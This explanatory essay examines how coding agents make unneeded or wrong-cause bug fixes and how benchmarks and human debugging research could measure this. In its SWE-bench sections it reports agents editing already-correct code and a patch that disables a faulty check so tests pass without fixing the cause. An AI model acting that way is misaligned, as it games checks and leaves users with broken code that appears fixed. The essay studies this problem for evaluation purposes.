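# Do coding agents fix bugs that do not exist, and how would we measure it

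## What it means to fix a bug that does not exist

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and correcting it. Software teams now routinely give this work to coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop. An agent usually starts from an issue (a written report of a problem in a software project) and finishes by submitting a patch (a set of changes to files).

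Some issues describe a problem that no longer exists or never did. Others describe a real problem, but the agent edits code that isn't causing it. In both cases, the agent can still produce a patch, a plausible explanation, and passing tests.

### From an issue to a patch

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs. The software around the model, known as the harness, gives it tools, instructions and a working environment. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. After a tool call, the harness adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model sends a final message, regardless of the state of the code.

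Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works* lists the typical steps for fixing failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. An agent can depart from these steps, and a good one often should, because none of them checks whether the failing tests are correct.

Agents often start without a failing test. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2026), a survey of 242 studies, points out that issue resolution, unlike the older task of automated program repair, does not assume a test that triggers the bug. It is then up to the agent to reproduce the bug, which means making the reported failure happen on the unmodified code.

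### Tests and how benchmarks use them

A test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the test expectation, which is the result the test's writer has declared correct. The Debugging Book's *Introduction to Debugging* uses a small Python function that strips formatting marks from web text. Given `<b>"foo"</b>`, the function should return `"foo"` with the quotation marks, and that is the test expectation. An early version returns `foo` without them, so the test fails. Programmers call a failing test red and a passing test green.

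Benchmarks for coding agents score patches with tests of this kind, and most are modeled on *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *SWE-bench* started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. It then ran the tests before and after the human fix and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

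The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. To score its patch, the benchmark restores the original code, adds the developers' tests, applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and they check whether the patch fixes the reported problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

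In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, the most of any model Jimenez and colleagues tested. Jiang and colleagues report that agents built on Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, resolve 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor.

In this design, every task comes from a fix that developers accepted, so every task requires a change and an empty patch always scores zero. Abstention, which means submitting no change to executable code, is therefore never the right answer. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* that training on tasks that always require a change has given current models an action bias, a tendency to make a change when none is needed.

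### Five cases

A fix can go wrong in at least five ways. The first four examples are invented, and the fifth is a simplified version of a real case.

1. The bug was already fixed: a developer cures a crash on Tuesday, and on Wednesday an agent working from the old report adds a second guard against it.
2. The behaviour is intended and the reporter has misread it: a user complains that a function returns times in UTC, as its documentation promises, and the agent converts them to local time.
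3. The fault lies in the test or the environment: a test fails only because the machine has the wrong version of Python, and the agent rewrites the function under test.
4. The model imagined the defect: an agent reviewing a file warns that a list might be empty, although every caller rules that out, and adds code to handle it.
5. The symptom is real but the diagnosis is wrong: a faulty check rejects valid input, and the agent switches the check off.

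In the first four cases the agent makes an unneeded fix, a change to working code meant to remove a bug that isn't there. In the fifth it makes a wrong-cause fix, a change made for a real symptom but based on a mistaken belief about its cause. A faulty test or environment is a borderline case, because the failing test is a real symptom and the agent has misjudged its cause. Changing the program is still an unneeded fix, because the program works and the correct response is to repair the test or environment.

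If the program already works, a script can detect an unneeded fix by checking whether the patch changes executable code. A wrong-cause fix is harder to detect because the code does need a change, so someone has to establish the true cause first.

Each of these cases occurs in practice. Gloaguen and colleagues cite earlier work in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of all bug reports, and a duplicate can easily stay open after the original is fixed. When they gave agents bugs that developers had already fixed, the agents still edited the code in 35 to 65% of cases. On misread behaviour, Herzig, Just and Zeller's *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013) reports a manual review of more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects, which judged 33.8% of the bug reports to be misclassified. Those reports had led to a new feature, a documentation update or an internal reorganisation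 of code, so many did call for some change, and only some would count as intended behaviour. As an example of environment faults, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) lists SWE-bench tests that could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version.

### Why passing tests cannot settle the matter

Passing tests do not show whether an agent left correct code alone. In the notation of Gloaguen and colleagues, *R* is the original code, *X\** is the developers' correct fix, *T\** is the set of tests, and *R* ∘ *X\** is the code with the fix applied, which passes all of *T\**. Suppose an agent receives this repaired code with the old issue and submits a further patch *Y*. The tests run on *R* ∘ *X\** ∘ *Y* and pass if *Y* is empty or if it is a hundred lines long but leaves the tested behaviour unchanged. The benchmark of Gloaguen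 and colleagues therefore also records whether *Y* is empty after changes to comments, documentation and tests are discarded.

A fix that addresses the wrong cause can also pass the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The check used a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number, and with evaluation off that function returned something Python treats as true whatever the input. The developers changed the check to test explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. An agent called CodeStory instead made the check run only when evaluation is on. This removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests, but with evaluation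 off the library would now accept a point whose coordinates really are imaginary.

Wang and colleagues examined passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened. When they ran all of each project's tests, instead of only the test files that the human fix had touched, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also generated new tests to compare each patch with the human one, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference is not necessarily an error, but of the 77 such patches they inspected by hand, 28.6% were certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. That estimate covers every kind of mistake, so it does not give the rate of wrong-cause fixes, but it does show that such fixes could be among the patches that pass.

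A failing test result is not conclusive either. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in that benchmark are broken, some because their tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass. The best models pass 80.3% of those tasks, so at least one task in ten must be both broken and passed.

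Outside a benchmark, the deciding tests sit in the same project as the code, where the agent can see and edit them. Take the function that drops quotation marks. Its real defect is a condition that mixes "and" and "or" without parentheses. Python groups "and" more tightly, so a double quotation mark gets special treatment even outside a formatting tag. A programmer can make the failing test pass by adding the parentheses, by returning `"foo"` whenever the input is exactly `<b>"foo"</b>`, or by changing the test's expected output to `foo`. The Debugging Book mocks the second option as using the "most obvious fix". The third leaves the program unchanged. It is right if the original expectation was wrong, but the passing test afterwards is no evidence either way.

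### Scientific debugging

If the outcome cannot show whether an agent understood the fault, the process that led to it might. In *Scientific Debugging*, the computer scientist Andreas Zeller describes a procedure modeled on the natural sciences. The programmer observes a failure, forms a hypothesis about its cause that fits the observation, and runs an experiment to test what the hypothesis predicts. If the prediction holds, the programmer refines the hypothesis, and if it fails, looks for another. The cycle repeats until no further refinement is possible. Zeller calls the resulting theory a diagnosis. It explains what the programmer has seen so far and predicts what will happen next, including that the failure will disappear after the fix. An agent's diagnosis, in the looser sense of the cause it settles on and acts on, may not have gone through any of these steps.

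Zeller's example is a small program that should sort the numbers on its command line. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. He recommends keeping a logbook, and his entries for this bug are roughly as follows.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Experiment | Observation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program works | It prints 11 14 | Run it | It prints 0 11 | Rejected |
| The zero is already in memory before printing | The first array element is 0 | Inspect it in a debugger | It is 0 | Confirmed |
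| The data are sound until the sorting function runs | On entry the array is 11, 14 and the size is 2 | Inspect both | The array is 11, 14, 0 and the size is 3 | Rejected |
| The wrong size causes the failure | With size 2 the output is right | Set the size by hand | As predicted | Confirmed |
| The calling line passes a size that is one too large | Correcting that line cures the failure | Edit and recompile | As predicted | Confirmed |

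The first row is the reproduction step. If somebody had already fixed the bug, the hypothesis that the program works would have held up, and the programmer could have stopped there.

The third row matters most because it distinguishes between two hypotheses, a fault inside the sorting function and a fault in the line that calls it, which predict different values on entry. A test is discriminating if its expected result differs between the current hypothesis and at least one rival. The final run of the program is not a discriminating test. Zeller's lecture slides, *Fixing the Defect*, show what he calls "ignorant surgery" on the same program, which shortens the sorting loop by one step. Because the size is one too large, the shortened loop stops in the right place and 11 and 14 come out correctly. But every caller that passes the correct size now gets back an array whose last element the function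 never sorted. A programmer with confirmation bias, who looks only for agreeing evidence, could skip the third row, shorten the loop, see the right output and conclude that the bug is fixed.

In his slides, Zeller sets two conditions that a suspected element must meet before a programmer fixes it. It must be a cause, so that changing it makes the failure disappear, and it must also be an error, meaning that it is incorrect in its own right. In his example, a program computes one customer's balance wrongly, and a programmer adds 45.67 to account 123. This corrects the balance but leaves the faulty code that computed it unchanged.

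He does not want the full procedure for every bug. For simple ones, he allows about ten minutes of quick, informal work before starting a logbook. A missing logbook therefore doesn't prove that a fix is bad, whether a person or an agent made it.

Language models can follow the procedure when the prompt describes it. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, had ChatGPT write a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment for each bug. A debugger ran the experiment, and the model then labelled the hypothesis rejected, supported or undecided, so a system like this automatically produces a logbook.

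Most coding agents leave a less tidy record called a trace, which lists messages, commands, outputs, edits and, where visible, reasoning in order. Anthropic's agent, for instance, saves every message, tool use and result to a file. A trace therefore usually includes experiments and observations, but it includes hypotheses and predictions only if the model wrote them down. Part of the reasoning may also be unreadable. In the Codex records that Bolin shows, reasoning appears as a short summary next to an encrypted block.

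The two remaining questions are how often coding agents make unneeded and wrong-cause fixes, and what a trace would have to contain to show that an agent tested its diagnosis before acting on it.

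## Studies of how programmers form and test hypotheses while debugging

Human programmers also fix the wrong thing, and researchers have studied this since the 1970s. Most of the studies are small, but they show the steps of careful and careless debugging, which helps us decide what to look for in an agent's trace. They also show how hard it is to record what a programmer believes about a bug while they are debugging it.

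### Hypotheses written down in stages

In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) asked 20 developers to write down their hypotheses while debugging three web programs of 36 to 45 lines, taken from Stack Overflow questions. The developers were recruited from a graduate software engineering course, but many also worked full-time in industry, and their median industry experience was two years. One program was supposed to make part of a page visible, but nothing appeared because the code called a function that returns a collection of page elements and treated the result as a single element.

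People often reject an idea before they mention it. To catch hypotheses early, Alaboudi and LaToza released information in three stages, and at each stage they asked for hypotheses and a way to test them:

1. For seven minutes, developers could read the bug report and use the program, but could not see its code.
2. For ten minutes, they could read the code and its documentation, but could not run or edit the code.
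3. For 20 minutes, they could edit and run the code and try to fix it.

A hypothesis counted as correct only if it gave a concrete cause that someone could check. Blaming "a third party library" was too vague, but blaming a wrong parameter value passed to that library was specific enough. The two researchers scored the hypotheses independently and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

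Each developer worked on one bug without help. In those 20 sessions, developers wrote 27 hypotheses in the first stage, three of them correct (11%). The total rose to 35 by the end of the second stage, with nine correct, and to 38 by the end of the third, with 15 correct (39%). The median was two hypotheses per defect, even though developers were pressed for as many as they could think of.

The 39% figure understates how well the developers did. Because they wrote so few hypotheses, 15 correct ones were enough for 75% of the unaided sessions to end with the right cause written down, though only 45% had it by the end of the second stage.

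Across all 60 sessions, with and without help, developers with a correct hypothesis by the second stage had about five times the odds of fixing the bug, according to a logistic regression. An early correct hypothesis might just be a sign of a better programmer. Alaboudi and LaToza adjusted for years of experience and scores on a short knowledge test, but with only 20 people, that can't rule out this explanation.

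The experiment with debugging aids gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the aid each developer received for each bug was randomly assigned. For one bug, each developer saw two suspicious places in the code. For another, they saw two candidate hypotheses with instructions for testing them. Each pair listed a wrong item first and a right one second.

| Aid | Sessions in which the developer fixed the bug |
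|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 |
| Two fault locations | 13 of 20 |
| Two candidate hypotheses | 16 of 20 |

Fault locations made no significant difference to whether developers fixed the bug or found a correct hypothesis. Some developers said that the locations narrowed their search but that they still didn't know what was wrong. With candidate hypotheses, the success rate rose from 55% to 80%. Alaboudi and LaToza describe developers who received these hypotheses as six times as likely to succeed, but that figure is an odds ratio of 6.24, adjusted for the task and the developer's background.

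Part of this gain may have come from the testing instructions. In one bug, a click handler was no longer bound to its object, and the correct hint was to check for something like `callback.bind(this)`, which is nearly the fix. But the wrong hint was just as detailed, so developers still had to work out which of the two explanations fitted their program.

Before the experiment, Alaboudi and LaToza also watched recordings of three developers who broadcast their work live. All three changed their code because of a wrong hypothesis. One of them had a C++ program that would not compile. He first blamed the input and output functions and replaced them with a simple print statement, but the error remained. He spent about 20 minutes trying suggestions from Stack Overflow and found the answer only after two viewers suggested that the compiler was not linking to a library correctly. In all three recordings,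 the developer knew to keep looking because the symptom remained after the wrong change, a clue that is missing when a change removes the symptom without fixing the cause.

### Professionals mostly speculate

Those developers wrote hypotheses because the researchers asked for them. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (Li and Coblenz, 2026) studied what professionals do without such a request. Researchers build a grounded theory from observations instead of starting with a theory and testing it. Li and Coblenz observed seven developers who shared their screens and thought aloud while working on their own codebases. They then analysed public recordings of five professionals who stream their work. The 12 people worked on 17 debugging tasks over about 11 hours.

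On average, developers spent 12% of their time reproducing the bug, 57% diagnosing it, 13% writing a fix and 18% checking the fix. In nine of the 17 tasks, they returned to diagnosis after trying a first fix. Failed first fixes are thus a normal part of professional debugging, and one in an agent's trace should not be treated as a sign of bad reasoning.

None of the 12 developers stated a formal hypothesis. They voiced what Li and Coblenz call speculations, loose ideas about what might be happening that were often too vague to test. One developer, working on a form that did not fill itself in properly, suspected conflicting components, the submit step, a parser on the server and the connection. The developer said it was better not to jump to conclusions, so checked none of these straight away and worked through the system in order, starting with the web page. That search eventually led to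 a particular operator in the code. Li and Coblenz also found that developers tried to learn only as much about the system as they needed for the fix.

Developers describe their work differently in interviews. For *How Developers Choose Debugging Strategies for Challenging Web Application Defects* (2025), Arab, Liang and colleagues interviewed 16 web developers with at least eight years of experience and concluded that forming hypotheses is the baseline for debugging. The interviewers had given them a list of strategies with hypothesis testing at the top, which may have encouraged that answer. Li and Coblenz think both accounts are partly true, because developers may remember a scientific process when they had actually made statements too vague to test, or too many to test one by one. They cite an earlier study that observed 12 people debugging the same database problem. It recorded 832 fifteen-second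 intervals of reading source code and 79 of stating and testing hypotheses.

A streamer trying to find out why an icon misbehaved said, "I guess we are saying that the icon is not set here?" He then set a breakpoint, which pauses the program so that the programmer can look at its data, and saw that the icons were there. Although he worded the guess casually, he really tested it, because the result could have gone either way. Someone labelling hypotheses in a trace would miss this one if they looked only for formal statements, but if they counted every "maybe it's the parser", they would give credit for ideas that nobody checked. It seems better to give speculation its own label and to record separately whether the person then did something that could have proved the idea wrong. Even good tests don't guarantee a fix, and this streamer had still not solved the problem after almost two hours.

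One of the 17 tasks was a bug that no longer existed. A developer working on an operating system kernel spent 2 hours and 25 minutes on a deadlock, a fault in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, including 12 minutes looking for earlier fixes, 52 minutes searching for the change that had introduced the bug, and 13 minutes reproducing it in a smaller setting. The developer then discovered that the latest patch had already fixed the bug, and wrote no fix. Another contributor had reapplied an old patch with the same description, which made the project's history confusing. This is only one case, but it shows that recognising an already-fixed bug can take an experienced developer a lot of work, and that a quick search for earlier fixes can miss one.

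The developers Arab and colleagues interviewed also described checking whether the reported behaviour is a defect. To avoid wasting time on non-issues, they look for tests or documentation showing that the behaviour is intended, or ask the people responsible for the product. These are accounts of good practice, and Arab and colleagues did not measure how often developers follow it.

### Sticking with a wrong hypothesis

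The classic study of how programmers handle a wrong hypothesis is Vessey's *Expertise in debugging computer programs* (1985). Vessey asked 16 programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane to debug a COBOL program that produced a sales report. They worked on paper with the code, some input data, and the correct and incorrect output, and talked aloud throughout.

The report listed sales by branch, salesperson and customer, and was meant to print each number only when it changed. When a number changed, the program switched on a flag, printed the number and switched the flag off. Vessey deleted the line that switched one of the flags off, so after the first change, that number appeared on every line.

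Nine programmers stated a total of 19 hypotheses. The most common, stated nine times, was that the program failed to clear the print line between records. Another five were that the program failed to update the stored number it used to detect a change. The printed output already ruled out both. If the program had not been clearing the line, the numbers would have repeated from the start, but the first part of the report was correct. If it had not been updating the stored number, it would have printed a new line of totals after every record, but it didn't. Vessey observed that programmers looked for the statement they thought was missing without asking what the output would look like if it were missing.

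Five programmers presented eight wrong repairs between them. Four cleared a print line that the program already cleared, and three reset stored numbers that it already reset. The last added an unnecessary check before printing the numbers that kept repeating. In the terms used for agents, all eight were wrong-cause fixes.

Vessey divided the programmers into experts and novices and found that the experts' first guesses were no better than the novices'. She concluded that the experts differed in being less committed to their guesses. Four of the novices settled on a hypothesis early and were so sure of it that they either did not try to understand the program or did not evaluate their change. Two experts and two other novices stated a hypothesis but kept reading with an open mind. The four committed novices seem to show confirmation bias, which psychologists have studied with much simpler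 laboratory tasks.

Vessey classified programmers as experts or novices by how smoothly they worked through the task, not by their experience. Her experts switched between activities less often and jumped around the program less. Someone whose repair failed had to start again, which added switches and jumps, so a mistake could itself put a programmer in the novice group. This makes it less surprising that all five programmers who made wrong repairs were novices. Managers also rated the programmers separately. Their ratings matched Vessey's for only 10 of the 16 people, but they too rated four of those five as novices. The link between being a novice and making wrong repairs is therefore probably not just an artefact of her method, but the evidence comes from very few people.

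In a companion conference paper about the same programmers, *Expertise in Debugging Computer Programs* (Vessey, 1985), two people who did not know the theory labelled the transcripts phrase by phrase. Experts devoted more of their talk than novices did to finding clues and evaluating information, and less to making repairs. Vessey had predicted that these differences would be larger for the harder version of the bug, but they weren't.

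### Right diagnosis, wrong patch

A programmer can also understand a bug and still fail to fix it. In six of the 20 unsuccessful sessions in Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, the developer had a correct hypothesis by the second stage. Comments and code edits suggest that these developers knew the cause but not how to write the repair.

Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, found something similar with larger programs. They hired 12 practitioners, 11 of them professional software engineers, to work on 27 real bugs in `find` and `grep`, widely used command-line tools with 17,000 and 19,000 lines of code. For each bug, participants received a short report, a failing test and a large set of regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works. They then answered questions about the fault's location, its cause, their patch and their confidence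 in it.

Participants gave essentially the same locations and diagnosis for each bug, but their patches were less reliable. Of all the patches, 97% made the failing test pass, but the researchers judged only 63% correct after reviewing the code. Three-quarters of the incorrect patches either broke something else or fixed the bug only partly.

One of the bugs shows how this can happen. The command `find -mtime -2` listed files exactly two days old instead of files less than two days old. The program called a function twice to read the minus sign, but the first call moved past the sign, so the second call read only "2". One incorrect patch moved back to the sign after the first call, but only if it was a minus, so `-mtime -2` worked and `-mtime +2` was still broken. Whoever wrote the patch had found the right part of the code and apparently the right cause.

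Counting every bad patch as a wrong diagnosis would therefore exaggerate how often people, or agents, misunderstand a bug, so the diagnosis needs to be scored separately. Because the participants largely agreed, Böhme and colleagues published the participants' diagnoses and fault locations as a benchmark called DBGBench, which researchers can use to check the output of automated tools. The sample may not be typical, since only 12 of the 89 engineers they invited finished.

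### What each kind of record misses

| Study | How the researchers captured hypotheses | What the method can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Vessey | Thinking aloud, with transcripts | Ideas that people reject silently; talking also slows thought |
| Alaboudi and LaToza | Written forms at three fixed stages | The natural order of work, and whether people would have formed a hypothesis without the form |
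| Böhme and colleagues | A questionnaire for each bug | Abandoned ideas, and the order of events |
| Arab and colleagues | Interviews about past bugs | Differences between what people did and what they remember |
| Li and Coblenz | Thinking aloud, mostly with screen recordings | Silent reasoning, and changes in behaviour in front of an audience |

The choice of method strongly affects the results. Every developer in the unaided sessions of Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment wrote at least one hypothesis, because a form asked for one. Nine of Vessey's 16 programmers stated a hypothesis aloud, and none of Li and Coblenz's 12 stated a formal one. The researchers were probably counting different things, since programmers are unlikely to differ this much.

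How a study defines a hypothesis also affects its findings. Most of Vessey's programmers repaired the flag, but only one named it as a hypothesis. She did not count reasoning that led straight from understanding the program to a repair, so many correct diagnoses did not qualify as hypotheses. She concluded that people can find a bug without first stating the right hypothesis. The same may be true of an agent that reads the code, sees the fault and corrects it.

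Video helps because it records what people do as well as what they say. Böhme and colleagues recorded screens in their pilot study but not in the main one, because the files were too large to transfer. The main study therefore has participants' conclusions, but only their own accounts of how they reached them. Some participants also said they found it hard to separate time spent on diagnosis from time spent on the fix. An agent's trace avoids some of these problems, but some reasoning can still go unrecorded, as it can with people.

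### Behaviours that went with success and failure

In Alaboudi and LaToza's study, the clearest sign that a programmer would later succeed was having a specific, correct hypothesis about the bug's cause early, before editing any code. The participants were 20 graduate students, many of whom were also working developers, and the programs they debugged were very short.

Vessey found that working programmers who held on to a hypothesis despite evidence against it tended to make wrong repairs. Two of the programmers also used what she calls a "shotgun" approach, changing one thing after another in the hope that something would work and relying on the researcher to tell them when they had got it right. An agent that edits and reruns the tests until they pass, without saying why it expects each edit to help, does much the same thing.

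*Representing and Teaching Knowledge for Troubleshooting/Debugging* (Wescourt and Hemphill, 1978) had already described similar habits in some students learning to program. These students tested too little, ignored available information about a bug's effects, quickly tried small and sometimes irrational repairs, and backtracked poorly when a repair failed. Wescourt and Hemphill had hoped to establish this with a formal model of the students' behaviour, but the method didn't work on their data, and they call their conclusions informal.

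Checking a patch against more than the reported failure is useful. The evidence is a study by Böhme and colleagues, which used real bugs but only 12 practitioners.

Stating more hypotheses does not show that someone is debugging well. In Vessey's study, novices stated more hypotheses than experts did, perhaps because people who make more mistakes go on to consider more causes. Similarly, an agent that lists five possible causes has not necessarily reasoned better than one that lists a single cause and tests it.

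It is also unclear whether teaching these behaviours helps. Wescourt and Hemphill gave some novices a text explaining a few general debugging strategies. Those novices seemed to use the strategies slightly more than the others did, but they solved no more of the test problems. Although the study was small and had several flaws, its result fits Wescourt and Hemphill's view that experts' skill may come mainly from specific knowledge gained through experience rather than from better general strategies.

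If that is right, results from students need careful interpretation. In their pilot study, Böhme and colleagues gave five graduate students, who all rated themselves advanced or expert in C, a day to fix as many bugs as they could. The students produced five patches between them, while the professionals in the main study took 21.5 hours on average to work through 27 bugs. Students who make hasty repairs may be reasoning badly, or they may not know enough to do anything else.

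## Laboratory studies of confirmation bias in people and language models

Psychologists study reasoning separately from knowledge by using puzzles that need almost no knowledge. In the best known, a player tries to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Researchers have since given versions of this puzzle to software developers and language models.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. Each session went as follows:

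1. The experimenter told the student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule about how three numbers relate to each other.
2. The student wrote down another three numbers and a reason for choosing them.
3. The experimenter said whether the new numbers fitted the rule.
4. The student repeated steps 2 and 3 until highly confident, and then announced a rule.
5. If the rule was wrong, the experimenter said so and the student carried on. The session ended when the student found the rule, gave up or ran out of time after 45 minutes.

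The rule was that the numbers must be in increasing order, but most students thought of a narrower one. One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All four fit the rule, and she announced that each number is two more than the last. After learning that this was wrong, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. She announced two more wrong rules before she found the right one.

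Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. To measure how students tested their ideas, Wason compared each reason they wrote down with the set of numbers it accompanied and with every set they tried later. He counted a set as incompatible if it contradicted the reason, and as compatible otherwise. Up to the first announcement, the average ratio of incompatible to compatible sets was 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 tried no incompatible sets. The 22 also announced a rule sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets, compared with 8.0 for the six who were right.

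The ratio compares an early reason with every later test, so a student who keeps changing their mind collects incompatible tests even without trying to refute their current idea. The 1.79 therefore reflects how willing students were to change their ideas as well as how willing they were to look for contrary evidence. Students also chose their own tests, so the experiment can't show that incompatible tests caused the success.

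Students' behaviour after announcing a wrong rule is perhaps better evidence of commitment to a hypothesis. After more than half of the wrong announcements, the next three numbers the student proposed still fitted the rejected rule. Three students later announced the same rule again in different words. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which a believer blames a failed spell on how it was pronounced.

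### When an expected success can refute a hypothesis

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) showed that the advice many readers took from Wason's study, to test cases that should fail, is often wrong. A positive test checks a case that should fit the rule if the hypothesis is true, and a negative test checks one that shouldn't. Either kind can refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis overlaps with the true rule.

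Suppose a player believes that the numbers must go up in twos.

| True rule | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Can never refute the belief: 6, 8, 10 fits, and so does every other set that goes up in twos | Can refute it: 2, 4, 7 fits, although the player expected it not to |
| Three even numbers | Can refute it: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Can refute it: 4, 6, 2 fits |
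| Consecutive even numbers | Can refute it: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Can never refute it: any set that doesn't go up in twos breaks the true rule too |

Wason's game is the case in the top row, where positive tests are useless. In the bottom row, a player who followed the popular advice and ran only negative tests would never discover the mistake.

Players don't know which row they are in, but Klayman and Ha show that they can still make a sensible choice. Let *p* be the share of all cases that truly fit the rule, and suppose the hypothesis is about the right size, so that it also predicts a share *p*. Let *a* be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and *b* the chance that a negative test does. Cases that the hypothesis wrongly includes make up *p* × *a* of the total, and cases that it wrongly leaves out make up (1 − *p*) × *b*. Since the hypothesis and the truth are the same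 size, these two amounts must be equal, which gives

*a* / *b* = (1 − *p*) / *p*

When fewer than half of all cases fit the rule, positive tests are more likely than negative tests to refute a wrong hypothesis. Most bugs meet this condition. Suppose a program crashes on 1% of files, and a programmer thinks it crashes on exactly the files with an accented letter in their name, which also make up 1%. If the program crashes on only half of those files, trying one has a 50% chance of proving the programmer wrong, while trying a file with no accented letter has a chance of about 0.5%.

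Positive tests fail in Wason's game because the usual guess is far too narrow. About one in six sets of three numbers fits the rule, which is that the numbers increase, but only a tiny fraction fit the usual guess, which is that they go up in twos. Klayman and Ha also describe a later version in which the experimenters labelled sets DAX if they fitted the rule and MED if they didn't. Players did much better, although they ran even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated MED as a second hypothesis and ran positive tests of that as well.

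Whether a test in an agent's trace suggests confirmation bias therefore depends on whether the test would probably have come out differently if the hypothesis were false. Running a test that the agent expects to pass is not in itself a sign of bias.

### What makes a test informative

In an example from Klayman and Ha, people who wanted to find out whether someone was an extrovert often asked what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts can answer this as well as extroverts can, so the questioner learns almost nothing about which one the person is.

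Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a result should count. For a hypothesis *H*, a single rival *R* and a result *E*, it reads

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) / [P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*E* given *R*) × P(*R*)]

Suppose an online shop still shows the old price after a price update. A programmer thinks there is a 70% chance that the page is using an outdated copy from the cache, which stores data temporarily to avoid repeated lookups, and a 30% chance that the update never reached the database. The programmer could reload the page or look up the price directly in the database. The probabilities below are invented, and they allow for complications such as the cache expiring between visits.

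| Test and result | Probability if the cache is at fault | Probability if the database is at fault | Belief in the cache afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reload: old price | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Reload: new price | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Database: new price | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Database: old price | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 |

For the top row, the products are 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for the cache and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the database, so the belief that the cache is at fault becomes 0.63 / 0.87, or 0.72. For the new price in the database, the second product is only 0.03, so the belief rises to 0.63 / 0.66, or 0.95. Both results are equally likely if the cache is at fault. The beliefs differ because a database fault would also make the old price on the page likely, but would make the new price in the database unlikely.

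The expected results in this table are the ones in which the cache hypothesis gains support, but a good test also puts that hypothesis at risk. If the database turns out to hold the old price, belief in the cache drops to 0.21. Klayman and Ha suggest judging a test by how far it should move a belief on average, in either direction. With two hypotheses, this works out as

2 × P(*H*) × P(*R*) × the difference between the two probabilities of the result

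which is 0.04 for reloading the page and 0.34 for querying the database. The programmer would need 19 independent results as weak as the old price on the page to match one look at the database. Reloading the same page 19 times wouldn't do it, because those results are not independent.

*Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing* (Calikli, Arslan and Bener, 2010) uses a related measure called severity, due to Karl Popper. Severity is the probability of a result under the hypothesis divided by its overall probability. It is 0.9 / 0.87, or 1.03, for the old price on the page and 0.9 / 0.66, or 1.36, for the new price in the database. Multiplying the initial belief of 0.7 by these values gives the updated beliefs in the table.

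A programmer who considers only one explanation for a bug may take a result that was 90% likely under that explanation as strong support for it, without considering how likely the result was under a rival explanation. Passing tests after a fix can mislead in the same way, as with the shortened loop in Zeller's sorting program. Later experiments with synthetic systems examine whether agents choose tests that distinguish between rival explanations.

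Nobody knows the exact probabilities in a real project, and a bug usually has more than two possible causes. If the programmer hasn't considered the true cause, even a very informative test between two other causes can increase confidence in a wrong answer.

### Testers and developers

Software testers face a similar choice between trying what the specification says a program should do and trying things it doesn't mention. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people of varying expertise tended to test only what the specification described. Greater expertise and fuller specifications reduced this tendency only partly.

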